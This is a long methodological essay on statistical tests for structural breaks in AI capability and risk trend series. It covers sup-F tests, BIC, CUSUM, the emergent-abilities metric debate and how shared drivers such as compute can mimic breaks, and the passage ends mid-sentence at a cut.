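# Telling real breaks in AI capability and risk trends from the effects of hidden common drivers

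## What counts as a break, and how a shared cause can produce one

Researchers track AI progress and the harm AI does with time series, such as test scores by release date, software flaws by year, and reported incidents by month. Most of these series rise, but occasionally one jumps or starts to rise faster. Anyone forecasting from it then has to decide whether the thing it measures changed or something else moved at the same time. In statistics, a structural break is a lasting change in the parameters of a trend, such as its level or slope. A common driver is a cause that moves several series at once, and it is hidden when the analyst leaves it out.

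Two indices of AI capability began rising faster in 2024. The research organisation Epoch AI found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by about 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and about 15.5 points a year afterwards. It also found a 40% speed-up from October 2024 in the time horizon, a measure published by the evaluation organisation METR. Because the two indices come from different teams using different methods, each result may make the other more credible. However, Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, suggests that a measurement artefact common to both indices could explain the change. If so, the two results would not be separate confirmations of a break.

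The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. It was about 5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 137 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025. The ECI is a single score per model, which Epoch fits to results on many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks). On its scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

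Training compute is the total computation used to make a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. Epoch AI's rough estimates are 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2 and 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, about 11,000 times as much. Inference compute is the computation a model uses while answering or acting. Reasoning models use a lot of it because developers train them, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through long intermediate steps before answering. Epoch dates the first reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, to September 2024.

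### Level shifts, slope changes and break dates

The table shows the first six years of a hypothetical index that starts at 10 and gains 2 points a year, followed by three versions with a break.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 |
| Level shift | 10 | 12 | 14 | 21 | 23 | 25 |
| Slope change | 10 | 12 | 14 | 18 | 22 | 26 |
| Both | 10 | 12 | 14 | 23 | 27 | 31 |

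A level shift is a one-off jump after which the old slope continues. Here, the index gains 5 extra points after year 3, then goes on gaining 2 a year. A slope change is a lasting change in how fast the series rises or falls. In the third row, the yearly gain goes from 2 to 4, so the slope ratio (slope after the break divided by slope before it) is 2. The break date is the analyst's estimate of when the break occurs. It is year 3 for the slope change, but yearly data can only place the level shift somewhere between years 3 and 4.

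Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, put both kinds of change into one equation:

$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 T + \beta_2 X_t + \beta_3 T X_t$$

$T$ is time, and $X_t$ is 0 before the event and 1 after it. $\beta_1$ is the old slope, $\beta_2$ the level shift and $\beta_3$ the slope change. $\beta_2$ is the size of the jump at the break only if $T$ counts from the break. If $T$ is the year number instead, $\beta_2 = -6$ for the slope-change row, even though the values in that row never drop.

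Health researchers usually know when the event they are studying happened, such as the day a ban came into force. AI forecasters mostly do not, so their problem is closer to one that *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018) describes in economics. There, a regression's coefficients are constant within each period but may change between periods, and the analyst has to estimate the dates of those changes along with the other unknowns. A break in this sense is a change in a model's coefficients, so it depends on which model the analyst fits.

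### The axis and the curve

A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year gains 7 in its first three years and 56 in the next three. It looks flat and then seems to take off on a linear axis, but it is a straight line with no break on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal ratios. Fitting two straight segments to the raw numbers will still produce a break date, and repeating the fit after a few more doublings will produce a later one.

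Time horizons behave much like this. They rose by about 17 minutes in the eighteen months between GPT-4 and o1-preview, then by about 152 minutes in the under four months between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Steady doubling alone produces such contrasts. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore uses the logarithm of the time horizon, and finds strong evidence that even the logarithm has sped up relative to a straight line through the data from 2023 onward.

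Whether a trend has a break depends on the kind of curve being fitted as well as on the axis. A quadratic fits the series 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, 36 with no break, but an analyst who allows only straight segments would find an obvious one. When Epoch AI dated the ECI's bend to April 2024, it compared a line with one kink against a line with none, and left the comparison with smooth exponential growth for later. Epoch AI has also acknowledged that a single breakpoint is a simplification and that real accelerations may be more continuous.

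There is at least a case for putting minutes on a logarithmic scale, but nobody knows the right axis for "capability". Lewis argues that no existing measure has units that always stand for the same amount of "better", the way one degree Celsius always stands for the same amount of "hotter". Still, smoothly stretching an axis cannot create a sharp corner, because the ratio of the slope just after a point to the slope just before it stays the same. However, Epoch's analysis rests on 17 record-setting models, too few to tell a corner from a gradual bend. Some scales also have corners built in, for instance where an easy test stops and a harder one takes over.

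### The dispute over emergent abilities

AI researchers have already argued at length about whether a jump in ability came from the models or from the scoring. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They plotted scores against training compute and found curves that stayed near chance across several orders of magnitude, then rose sharply. GPT-3 began to solve short arithmetic problems at about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and Google's LaMDA at about 10²³. On a test of word meaning, even the largest versions of GPT-3 and DeepMind's Chinchilla did no better than guessing, but Google's PaLM beat chance at 2.5 × 10²⁴. If abilities arrive this way, we can't predict from small models which abilities, including dangerous ones, larger models will have.

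Wei and colleagues themselves noted that exact-match scoring, which gives credit only when the whole answer is right, can hide gradual improvement. On six of their tasks, the probability that models gave to the right answer was already improving at model sizes where the usual scores were near chance. They did not think this fully explained the jumps, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks.

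The following year Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made the catch their main thesis. Language models write in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word fragment or a few digits. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, and an answer has $L$ tokens, the chance of a perfect answer is roughly $p^L$. For ten tokens:

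| Accuracy per token | Wrong tokens in ten, on average | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

The first column creeps up by 19 points while the last goes from near-failure to near-mastery. Lower down it is worse. A model that gets half its tokens right has an exact-match rate of about 0.001, so on a hundred questions it will usually score zero and look wholly incapable. (The formula assumes that errors on different tokens are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues say that this is false, and use it as an approximation.)

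They then rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens, and the jumps became smooth slopes. With a larger set of test questions, even the small models scored above chance on exact match. Many claims of emergent abilities came from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. More than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed there appeared under just two metrics, exact match and an all-or-nothing multiple-choice grade.

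Critics objected to the replacement metrics. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that *token edit distance*, the number of tokens one would have to change, treats 2724 as nearly right for 4237 + 5487 because only one digit is wrong, even though the correct sum is 9724 and the answer is off by 7,000. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) makes a similar criticism of the Brier score, which squares the gap between a model's stated probabilities and the truth. On a four-option test with the right answers evenly spread, a model that always gives option A a probability of 1 averages 1.5, and a model that always gives each option a probability of a quarter averages 0.75. Lower is better, so the second model scores better, although neither can tell a right option from a wrong one.

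Better evidence for real jumps comes from tracking probabilities during training. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied small Pythia models of five sizes, with ten training runs at each size. On tasks such as continuing a repeated string of numbers, the probability of the correct next token stayed tiny, then jumped between one saved checkpoint and the next. Probability is continuous, so a scoring threshold can't explain the jump. Copying attention patterns (which previous tokens the model draws on) from the later checkpoint into the earlier one reproduced most of the gain.

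Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, complicate both positions. They trained hundreds of small models on addition, varying the random seed that sets a model's starting weights. At many sizes the runs fell into two clusters, one that could add numbers longer than any in training and one that could not. The clusters remained when the researchers used a continuous error score. The share of successful runs mostly grew gradually with size, even where the most common result jumped. So a given model's jump in ability can be real even though the chance of getting such a model changes slowly with size. Large models are too expensive to train many times, so a chart of them normally shows only one run per size.

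*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps in behaviour but not others, and that nobody can yet say in general which jumps reflect a changed mechanism. Where continuous scores work, they can greatly improve forecasts. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a finding that they make five well-known benchmarks more than 80% predictable from 0.01% of the target compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking a claimed jump against other metrics, other prompts and separate slices of the test, since pooling easy and hard questions can also create a threshold.

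All-or-nothing scores are still valid. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and the exact-match curve may be the one that matters to someone who needs working software. But that curve is a poor guide to whether the pace of the underlying improvement has changed.

### Causes that several series share

A bend that appears in every metric can still be less informative to a forecaster than it seems, because one change in a shared driver can bend them all. Suppose compute grows by 1 unit a year and then by 2. One index gains 3 points per unit of compute and another gains 5. Both slopes double on the same date, the first from 3 to 6 points a year and the second from 5 to 10. Both bends come from the same change in compute growth, so a third index that responds to compute would add no new information.

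Medical researchers have faced this problem for longer. Italy banned smoking in public places in January 2005, and in their worked example Lopez Bernal and colleagues estimate that hospital admissions for acute coronary events fell by 11%. They also name other possible explanations for the fall. A healthy-eating campaign could have reduced the number of coronary events by improving people's heart health. A new blood test for heart damage, which Italy had been phasing in since 2000, could have changed which patients were diagnosed, and so changed the number of events recorded even if people's health stayed the same.

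Four kinds of driver recur in AI data:

- Inputs, such as training or inference compute, which raise many scores together because the models really are better.
- Changes to the test, as when its makers add harder tasks or revise the scoring.
- Selection of which models or events enter the series; if a chart keeps only record-setting models, for example, more frequent releases can look like faster progress.
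- Reporting effort, where a new rule, or more people looking, raises a count of flaws or incidents without any change in how many exist.

Several possible causes of a break can arrive at once. Epoch AI notes that more inference compute, heavier reinforcement learning and the first written-out reasoning all came within the same few months of 2024, so we can't tell from the date of the acceleration alone which of them caused it.

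### What a forecaster does with each kind

For the earlier index that gained 2 points a year, a projection made in year 6 for year 10 would be 28 without a break, 33 after the level shift, and 42 after the slope change.

Suppose the 5-point jump came from a revised test that gives every model 5 extra points. The published index will still be 33 in year 10, but the models will be only as capable as a score of 28 indicated on the old test. A regulator who had set a trigger at 30 would then act before the models reached the capability the trigger was meant to catch. If faster compute growth caused the slope change, the improvement is real, but the index reaches 42 only if that faster growth continues. If compute growth returns to its old rate in year 6, the index will be 34 in year 10.

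Forecasting is hardest just after the break, when people most want a forecast. In year 4, the level-shift series has only one new point, 21. The forecast for year 10 is 33 if that point reflects a one-off jump, and 63 if it is the first year of a new slope of 7 points a year.

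## Testing for a break when its date is unknown

Even a perfectly steady trend will seem to bend now and then if the scores are noisy. The analyst therefore needs to know how often noise alone would produce a bend as sharp as the one in the chart. A segmented trend is the usual starting point:

$$y = a + bt + d(t-\tau)_+ + e$$

Here $y$ is the score, $t$ is the release date, $a$ is the level at $t = 0$, $b$ is the slope before the break, and $\tau$ is the break date. The error $e$ is the part of the score that the trend doesn't explain. The small plus sign means that the bracket equals zero until $\tau$ and $t - \tau$ afterwards, so $d$ is the change in slope and the slope ratio is $(b+d)/b$. If $d = 0$, there is no break. The two lines meet at $\tau$, so a level shift would need its own term.

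### When the date is known

Twelve imaginary models come out at equal intervals and score as follows:

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 11 | 12 | 15 | 14 | 19 | 19 | 23 | 24 | 29 | 30 | 35 | 36 |

Suppose a new training method arrived just after model 7, and the analyst chose that date before seeing any scores. A straight line through all twelve points rises 2.38 points per model and has a sum of squared residuals (SSR) of 23.48. A line allowed to bend at model 7 rises 1.92 points per model before the bend and 2.98 after it, with an SSR of 13.52.

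The bent line was bound to fit better, because an extra term always reduces the SSR. If $d$ is really zero and the errors are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, the extra term fits only noise, and on average it lowers the SSR by $\sigma^2$. The remaining SSR, divided by the number of points minus the number of fitted coefficients, is also an estimate of $\sigma^2$. The Chow F-statistic is the ratio of the two:

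$$F = \frac{(SSR_0 - SSR_1)/k}{SSR_1/(n-m)}$$

$SSR_0$ comes from the straight line and $SSR_1$ from the bent one. $k$ is the number of coefficients allowed to change (here 1), $n$ the number of points (12), and $m$ the number of coefficients in the bent line (3). Without a break, $F$ should be near 1. Here it is 9.95 divided by 1.50, or 6.62. With normally distributed errors and no break, $F$ exceeds 5.12 in only 5% of such series, so the analyst concludes that the slope changed.

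### Searching for the date

An analyst with no date in mind will probably try them all. These are the F-statistics for a bend at each model from 2 to 10:

| Bend at model | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 2.3 | 3.6 | 8.1 | 6.6 | 8.4 | 6.6 | 5.9 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

The largest statistic is 8.42, at model 6. But the 5.12 threshold is for a single date fixed in advance, and this analyst tested nine. Nine independent tests at the 5% level would give at least one false alarm 37% of the time. Tests at neighbouring dates use the same data and tend to agree, so the false alarm rate for this search is lower, but still nearly 20%.

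As Casini and Perron recount, Quandt proposed in 1960 to use the largest statistic over all candidate dates, and Andrews worked out its behaviour in general form in 1993. The result is the Quandt–Andrews or sup-F test. Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, gives corrected 5% thresholds for large samples. For a search that leaves out the first and last 15% of the sample, they compare with the ordinary ones like this:

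| Coefficients allowed to change | Date known | Date searched for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.84 | 8.68 |
| 2 | 5.99 | 11.72 |

These thresholds are on the scale of $k$ times $F$, so those in the second row must be halved before they are compared with an F-statistic. Searching a wider range of dates requires a higher threshold. For example, leaving out only 5% at each end raises the 8.68 threshold to 9.71.

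The largest F-statistic for the twelve-model series is 8.42, which falls just short of the critical value. The analyst who searched for the date has weaker evidence of a break than the one who knew it, despite having a larger F-statistic. The break is real, though, because the scores come from a trend that rises 2 points per model up to model 7 and 3 points per model afterwards, plus errors of up to 2 points. The search missed the break, and its best guess at the date was one model too early.

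Andrews's thresholds assume a large sample and explanatory variables whose distribution stays the same over time. A time trend violates the second assumption. For twelve models with independent, normal errors, the correct threshold for this search is about 10. In *Structural Breaks*, Hansen (2012) tested for a break in a forecasting equation for US GDP, fitted to quarterly data from 1960 to 2011. The break statistic was 27, which had a p-value of 0.008 under the large-sample theory but 0.106 when Hansen simulated the statistic's distribution. O'Reilly and Whelan (2005), in *Testing Parameter Stability*, found that Andrews's thresholds also perform poorly when the explanatory variables are highly persistent or the error variance changes, and they also recommend simulation. For a short AI series, that means generating many series with no break but similar noise, repeating the whole search on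 each, and counting how often the largest F exceeds the one from the real data.

### Several breaks, and choosing by BIC

The Bai–Perron method extends the search to several breaks. For a given number of breaks, it compares every way of cutting the series into segments of at least some minimum length and keeps the cuts with the lowest total SSR. A series of $T$ points has at most $T(T+1)/2$ possible segments, so a computer can fit each one once and then look for the best combination. To choose the number of breaks, Casini and Perron recommend first testing no break against any number of breaks up to a limit such as five, and then testing whether one more break helps.

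The order matters because a test for one break can miss two that offset each other, such as a speed-up followed by a return to the old pace. Casini and Perron also report that finding breaks one at a time, which works in many regressions, can fail for breaks in a linear trend. The standard theory assumes that each segment grows in proportion to the sample and that the errors do not follow a random walk. Two breaks split twelve models into segments of about four each, which is too few to rely much on the theory.

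The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is a simpler way to choose between one line and two. It rewards fit and penalises the number of parameters, $p$:

$$\text{BIC} = n\ln(SSR/n) + p\ln n$$

The straight line through the twelve scores has a BIC of 13.0, and the bent line, with four parameters if we count the date, has a BIC of 10.1. Lower is better, so we would accept a break using BIC but not using sup-F. With twelve points, the bent line has the lower BIC whenever the best F-statistic exceeds about 4.6, a laxer standard than the ordinary test for a date known in advance. BIC relies on a large-sample approximation and, in this form, on independent normal errors. It also treats the break date as an ordinary parameter, although the date means nothing if there is no break. In simulations that Casini and Perron cite, sequential tests estimated the number of breaks better than information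 criteria did.

Even when BIC correctly identifies a break in the data, the break can come from a change in how the quantity was measured. *Fifty years of primordial helium abundances* (2026) applied BIC and a similar criterion, AIC, to 72 published estimates of the share of helium left over from the Big Bang. Both criteria favoured several change points over a single trend. That share was fixed billions of years ago, so the change points reflect changes in how astronomers estimated it or in which estimates they published.

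### Monitoring, and probabilities for each date

Cumulative-sum (CUSUM) monitoring is useful when new points keep arriving. In its simplest form, the analyst fits a trend to a period thought to be stable, projects it forward, and keeps a running total of the forecast errors. If the old trend holds, positive and negative errors mostly cancel, but after a slope change the errors add up in one direction. A line fitted to the first seven models underpredicts all five later ones, and the running total rises from 0.1 to 3.4, 5.6, 11.0, and 15.4. An alarm goes off when the total leaves a band based on the usual size of the errors.

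This assumes that the baseline period had no break of its own and that the errors are independent with constant variance. A small error in the baseline slope also makes the total drift, so the band has to allow for uncertainty about the slope, as well as for repeated testing. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (Vera-Valdés, 2026) tested for faster warming at 432 successive end dates. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, it compared each result with the largest statistic that simulated series without acceleration produced across the 432 tests. Anyone who reruns a break test after each model release needs a similar correction.

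Bayesian change-point models give a probability for every candidate break date. The analyst assigns each date a prior probability and multiplies it by how well a break there predicts the data, averaged over the possible slopes and noise levels. The analyst then rescales the results to add up to 1. For the twelve-model series, with equal priors on the nine dates and flat priors on the coefficients and the logarithm of the noise level, the probability of a break is 22% at model 4, 18% at model 6, and 11% at model 7, the true date.

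These figures assume that exactly one break occurred. To estimate the probability that any break occurred, the analyst also has to specify in advance how large a slope change is plausible. A very wide prior on $d$ raises the probability of "no break" because it puts much of its weight on huge changes that the data then rule out. With twelve points, the answer can depend heavily on the choice of prior.

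### What goes wrong with AI data

All of these methods, as applied here, assume that the trend is straight between breaks, so they can find a break in a smooth curve such as 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, 36. Vera-Valdés proves that, with enough data, a break test is sure to report a break date for a trend that curves steadily upward. Testing for curvature directly, for example by adding a $t^2$ term, avoids reporting a false break.

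AI models also come out at irregular intervals, so a break inside a long gap, like the one between GPT-4 and o1-preview, can't be dated precisely. Numbering the models in order and ignoring their dates is worse, because it can make a steady trend appear to break. If capability rises steadily but releases become twice as frequent, the gain per model halves while the gain per month stays the same.

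Successive models, especially from one company, share data, methods and sometimes a base model, so if one scores above trend, the next is likely to as well. A run of correlated errors like this looks much like a new slope. In monthly temperature data, Vera-Valdés found that correlated errors raise the 5% threshold for a t-statistic from the usual 1.96 to between 2.5 and 2.6. Nobody can estimate this correlation well from a dozen models, so I would treat a break in an AI trend as unproven if it only just passes a test that assumes independent errors.

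A record series, which keeps only models that beat every earlier one, adds another difficulty. Suppose model quality varies randomly around a level that never changes. The best of three models is on average 0.85 standard deviations above that level, and the best of twelve is 1.63 above. The best model in a year with twelve releases will therefore tend to be better than the best in a year with three, even though the typical model has not improved.

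More frequent releases can raise a record series even without luck. If developers improve steadily but release only once a year, the latest public model is on average six months behind what they could release. With quarterly releases, the average lag is six weeks. During the switch, the public record catches up by four and a half months of progress, and in a short series this one-off gain can easily look like a faster slope.

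The points at the ends of a series influence its slope the most. In a separate line through the last five of the twelve models, 3 extra points on the final score would add 0.6 to the slope. Early points can matter just as much. *Think Fast* (2026), a study of how long a task AI models can complete without writing out their reasoning, had to set a minimum time horizon for very weak models. The estimated doubling time depended on that minimum when the fit included GPT-2 and GPT-3, but hardly changed with it when they were left out. Refitting the trend with each end point left out in turn is a quick check for this.

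### Breaks and random walks

A random walk is an extreme form of correlated errors in which each value is the previous value plus a new shock. Every shock is permanent, whereas a series that fluctuates around a fixed trend eventually returns to it. Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, showed that a trend with a single break can look like a random walk. If an analyst ignores the break, standard tests fail to reject the random walk, however long the series is.

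Perron re-examined 14 economic series that Nelson and Plosser had studied. After allowing for a one-time drop in level at the 1929 crash, he rejected the random walk for 11 of them. He also rejected it for US output after the Second World War, after allowing for a change in slope at the 1973 oil shock. On this view, nearly all the fluctuations were temporary, and only the crash and the oil shock had lasting effects.

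This conclusion depended on treating 1929 and 1973 as break dates chosen independently of the data. *Recursive and Sequential Tests of the Unit Root and Trend Break Hypotheses* instead used tests that search for the break date in postwar output data from seven countries. The tests could not reject a random walk for five of them, including the United States.

It is also easy to see a break where there is none. An index that gains either 1 or 3 points with each new model, depending on a coin flip, is a random walk with a constant average gain of 2. Over twelve models, there is an 11% chance that the index gains at least 50% more in the second six than in the first six, which would look like an acceleration on a chart.

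AI progress could plausibly follow a random walk, since developers keep a technique that works and later models inherit the gain. A forecaster who believes in a random walk would start from the latest score, assume the long-run average gain continues, and widen the error range as the horizon grows. One who believes in a break would project the new slope. Casini and Perron describe tests for a change in slope whose thresholds are nearly the same whether or not the errors follow a random walk, but a dozen models are too few for such tests to be very informative.

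### Carrying the uncertainty forward

In the twelve-model series, placing the bend at any model from 4 to 8 gives an F-statistic above 5.12. A bend at model 4 implies a late slope of 2.68 points per model and a slope ratio of 2.2, compared with 3.14 and 1.5 for a bend at model 8. An analyst who picks the best date and then treats it as known will report too narrow a range for the late slope.

The bootstrap can account for uncertainty about the break date. The analyst creates an artificial data set by resampling the real one, estimates the break date anew, and records the slope after it. The spread of slopes across a thousand such draws reflects uncertainty about both the date and the slope. In *TasteVal*, a test of AI skill at designing experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) found a 95% interval for the recent doubling time of 1.7 to 5.0 months when they re-estimated the date in every draw,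 and 2.3 to 4.8 months when they held it fixed.

The difference there was modest, but break dates can be much less certain. Hansen estimated that the break in the US GDP equation came in the last quarter of 1980. One standard method gave a 90% interval from 1979 to 1982, and another gave an interval from 1981 to 2011. The first is known to be too narrow when breaks are small, and the second may be too wide.

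### Placebo dates

Analysts often suspect a break at a particular date because something famous happened then. A placebo test runs the same analysis on ordinary dates to see whether the famous one stands out. *Coupled-NeuralHP* (Rafe and Das, 2026) did this for AI patent publications and Google searches for 20 AI-related terms in the United States. For each month of 2022, it compared separate models of the twelve months before and the twelve months after with a single model of both periods together. Four of the months had milestones, which were the releases of DALL-E 2, Stable Diffusion and ChatGPT and the White House's AI Bill of Rights. The other eight served as placebos.

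February, a placebo month, came first. November, when ChatGPT came out, ranked 11th of 12. On average the milestone months scored -2.09 and the placebo months -2.26, a negligible difference. (Rafe and Das write that no milestone made the top three, but their own table puts DALL-E 2's month second.)

I would not conclude from this that ChatGPT changed nothing. The windows for neighbouring months overlap almost entirely, so the window for December, a placebo month, contains nearly all of any change that ChatGPT caused. The shift in the estimated links between patents and searches, a different measure, was largest in ChatGPT's month. Even if November had ranked first, the result would not meet the usual 5% standard, because a given month tops a list of twelve by chance one time in twelve, or 8%. The study does show that testing only a famous date is not enough to locate a break. An analyst who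 had tested only April, DALL-E 2's month, would have found that splitting the data there improved the fit, and might not have learned that splitting it at February improved the fit more.

### Failing to find a break

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a break of a given size when there is one. Suppose the slope rises from 2 to 3 points per model after model 7 of twelve, and the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1 point. An analyst who knows the date will detect the change in about three out of four such series, while one who has to search for the date will detect it in about half. If the slope rises only to 2.5, the analyst who has to search will miss the change in more than four out of five series.

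Power is lowest for recent breaks, which matter most to forecasters. Hansen notes that sup-F tests have little power near the end of a sample, and in their usual form they exclude break dates in the last 15%. Waiting helps a lot, because a series twice as long carries about eight times as much information about the slope change if models keep arriving at the same rate and the break is in the middle. Evaluating twice as many models from the same period only doubles it, and adds less if their errors are correlated.

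A non-significant result should therefore come with the range of slope changes consistent with the data. Reporting only yes or no hides near misses. For example, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found a slope ratio of 1.95 in AI capability scores, just below its threshold of 2 for an acceleration.

Climate researchers have run into the same limits with far more data. Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024), in *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, looked for a recent increase in the warming rate in four temperature records covering 1850 to 2023 and found limited evidence of one. They also calculated, according to UC Santa Cruz (2024), that an increase in 2012 would have had to be at least 55% to be detectable by 2024, and that an increase of about 35% in 2010 would not be detectable until around 2035.

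Two years later, Foster and Rahmstorf did find an acceleration, with over 98% confidence. They had data for 2024, which was exceptionally warm. Carbon Brief's *Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015, study says* explains that they had also first removed natural influences on temperature, which Beaulieu had not done. Removing the effects of El Niño and the solar cycle left less noise that could obscure a change in the trend.

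## Separating a break from a cause that several series share

Foster and Rahmstorf could subtract El Niño and the solar cycle from the temperature record because scientists measure both of them separately. Someone studying an AI index would like to subtract compute growth, or whatever else may have bent the index, in the same way. One equation keeps the shared cause apart from the series' own trend:

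$$y_{it} = \alpha_i + \beta_i t + \lambda_i f_t + e_{it}$$

Here $y_{it}$ is the value of series $i$ at time $t$, and $f_t$ is the common driver. The loading $\lambda_i$ is the number of points the series gains when the driver rises by one unit. $\beta_i$ is the slope the series would have if the driver stayed constant, $\alpha_i$ is a constant, and $e_{it}$ is noise.

If the driver grows by $g$ units a year, the slope of the series is $\beta_i + \lambda_i g$. As long as the loading stays the same, a change in slope has two parts:

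$$\Delta\text{slope}_i = \lambda_i\,\Delta g + \Delta\beta_i$$

A chart of the series shows only their sum.

An index might gain 5 points for every tenfold rise in training compute, and another 3 points a year for other reasons, such as better algorithms. If compute grows by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year (about 3.2-fold), the index rises by 3 + 5 × 0.5 = 5.5 points a year. If compute growth then increases to 0.8 orders of magnitude a year (about 6.3-fold), the index rises by 3 + 5 × 0.8 = 7 points a year. The new slope is 1.27 times the old one, and any break test would detect the change in a long enough series, even though only the rate at which developers added compute changed.

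Two other changes would also have produced a slope of 7. The gains from other causes could have risen from 3 to 4.5 points a year, or the gain per tenfold rise in compute from 5 to 8, with compute growth staying at 0.5 in both cases. The three explanations fit the past equally well but imply different futures:

| What changed | Later slope if compute stops growing | If it grows by 0.5 a year | If it grows by 0.8 a year |
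|---|---|---|---|
| Compute growth | 3 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Gains from other causes | 4.5 | 7 | 8.5 |
| Gain per tenfold rise in compute | 3 | 7 | 9.4 |

(The last row assumes that only compute added after the change earns the higher rate. Otherwise the index would also jump.)

### When the driver is measured

An analyst who knows the loading can subtract $\lambda_i f_t$ from the series and test what is left for a break. Subtracting 5 points per order of magnitude leaves 3 points a year on both sides of the bend, so the index's own trend did not change.

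Usually, though, the analyst has to estimate the loading from the same series by regressing the score on time and compute together. Before the bend, compute rises in a straight line with time, so the score's rise of 5.5 points a year could come entirely from compute (at 11 points per order of magnitude), entirely from other progress, or from any mixture of the two. This problem is called collinearity, which means that two explanatory variables move together so closely that the analyst can't separate their effects using the data.

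Dividing the 1.5 increase in the slope by the 0.3 increase in compute growth gives a loading of 5, but only if nothing else changed at that date. The analyst is trying to find out whether anything else did. If the regression also allows $\beta$ to change at that date, the collinearity is perfect, and more years of the same data won't help. The analyst then has to estimate the loading from other variation in compute, such as swings at other times or differences in training compute between models released together.

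Some analysts instead plot the score against the driver, with no time axis. If the series depends on time only through the driver, the bend disappears. The example index doesn't meet that condition, because other causes add 3 points a year. It gains 11 points per order of magnitude of compute before the bend (5.5 ÷ 0.5) and 8.75 after it (7 ÷ 0.8), since those 3 points are now spread over a larger yearly increase in compute. The index therefore speeds up when plotted against time but slows down on the same date when plotted against compute, even though neither the loading nor the index's own trend has changed.

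### Moore's law and Wright's law

Forecasters of technology costs have argued about time and a driver for decades. Moore's law, in its general form, has the unit cost $c$ of a technology falling exponentially with time. In Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, cost falls as a power of cumulative production $x$, because makers learn by making:

$$c = Be^{-mt} \qquad\text{or}\qquad c = Bx^{-w}$$

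The difference matters for policy because a government can bring the cost down sooner by paying for more production under Wright's law, but not under Moore's law, where the cost falls regardless of what anyone does.

However, if cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate $g$, the laws describe the same curve, with $w = m/g$. Suppose a cost falls at a continuous rate of 10% a year while cumulative production grows at 20%. Then $w$ is 0.5, so each doubling of cumulative production, which takes about three and a half years, cuts the cost by 29%. The Moore curve also falls by 29% over that time.

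Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, found that this happens in practice. They collected cost and production data for 62 technologies, including beer, aluminium and transistors, over periods of 10 to 39 years. For each technology they fitted several laws to the data up to a given year, forecast the later costs, and measured the errors. Wright's law did best, but Moore's was close behind. Cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. The forecast errors differed about ten times more between technologies than between laws.

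Nagy and colleagues also tried a formula from the economist William Nordhaus that includes both time and cumulative production. It fitted the past well, but its forecasts were so erratic that they left it out of the final comparison. When two variables are collinear, a little noise can shift most of the estimated effect from one to the other. This hardly changes the fitted curve, but it can change the forecast a lot once the variables stop moving together. A regression of AI scores on both release date and compute has the same weakness.

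A technology whose production stalled or fell while engineers kept working on it would help tell the laws apart, but few of the 62 technologies fit that description. AI forecasters are in a similar position as long as compute keeps growing steadily.

### Adjusting for a consequence

Subtracting the driver can be a mistake even when its loading is well estimated. Suppose a new training method adds 1 point a year to the example index. Its success also attracts investment, which developers spend on chips, so compute growth rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and adds another 1.5 points a year. The method has therefore raised the slope from 5.5 to 8. An analyst who subtracts compute will find a rise only from 3 to 4, and may report that most of the acceleration had nothing to do with the method.

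Statisticians call this over-adjustment. The 2.5-point figure is the right estimate of how much the method sped up progress, and the 1-point figure is the right estimate of how much it would have done so if compute growth had stayed the same. An analyst can't learn the direction of causation from a regression. Dates help a little, because a driver that sped up only after the index did can't have caused the bend.

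### Control series and co-breaking

When nobody has measured the driver, a second series that responds to it can be used in its place. A control series is one exposed to the suspected driver but not to the suspected real change (or the reverse). Suppose the example index is A, and index B gains 2 points per order of magnitude of compute and 1 point a year from other causes. When compute growth rises from 0.5 to 0.8 orders of magnitude a year, B's slope rises from 2 to 2.6 points a year.

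Simply subtracting B from A doesn't remove the bend. The difference between them grows by 3.5 points a year before the change and 4.4 after it, because A responds more strongly to compute. The analyst has to weight B by the ratio of the loadings, 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5:

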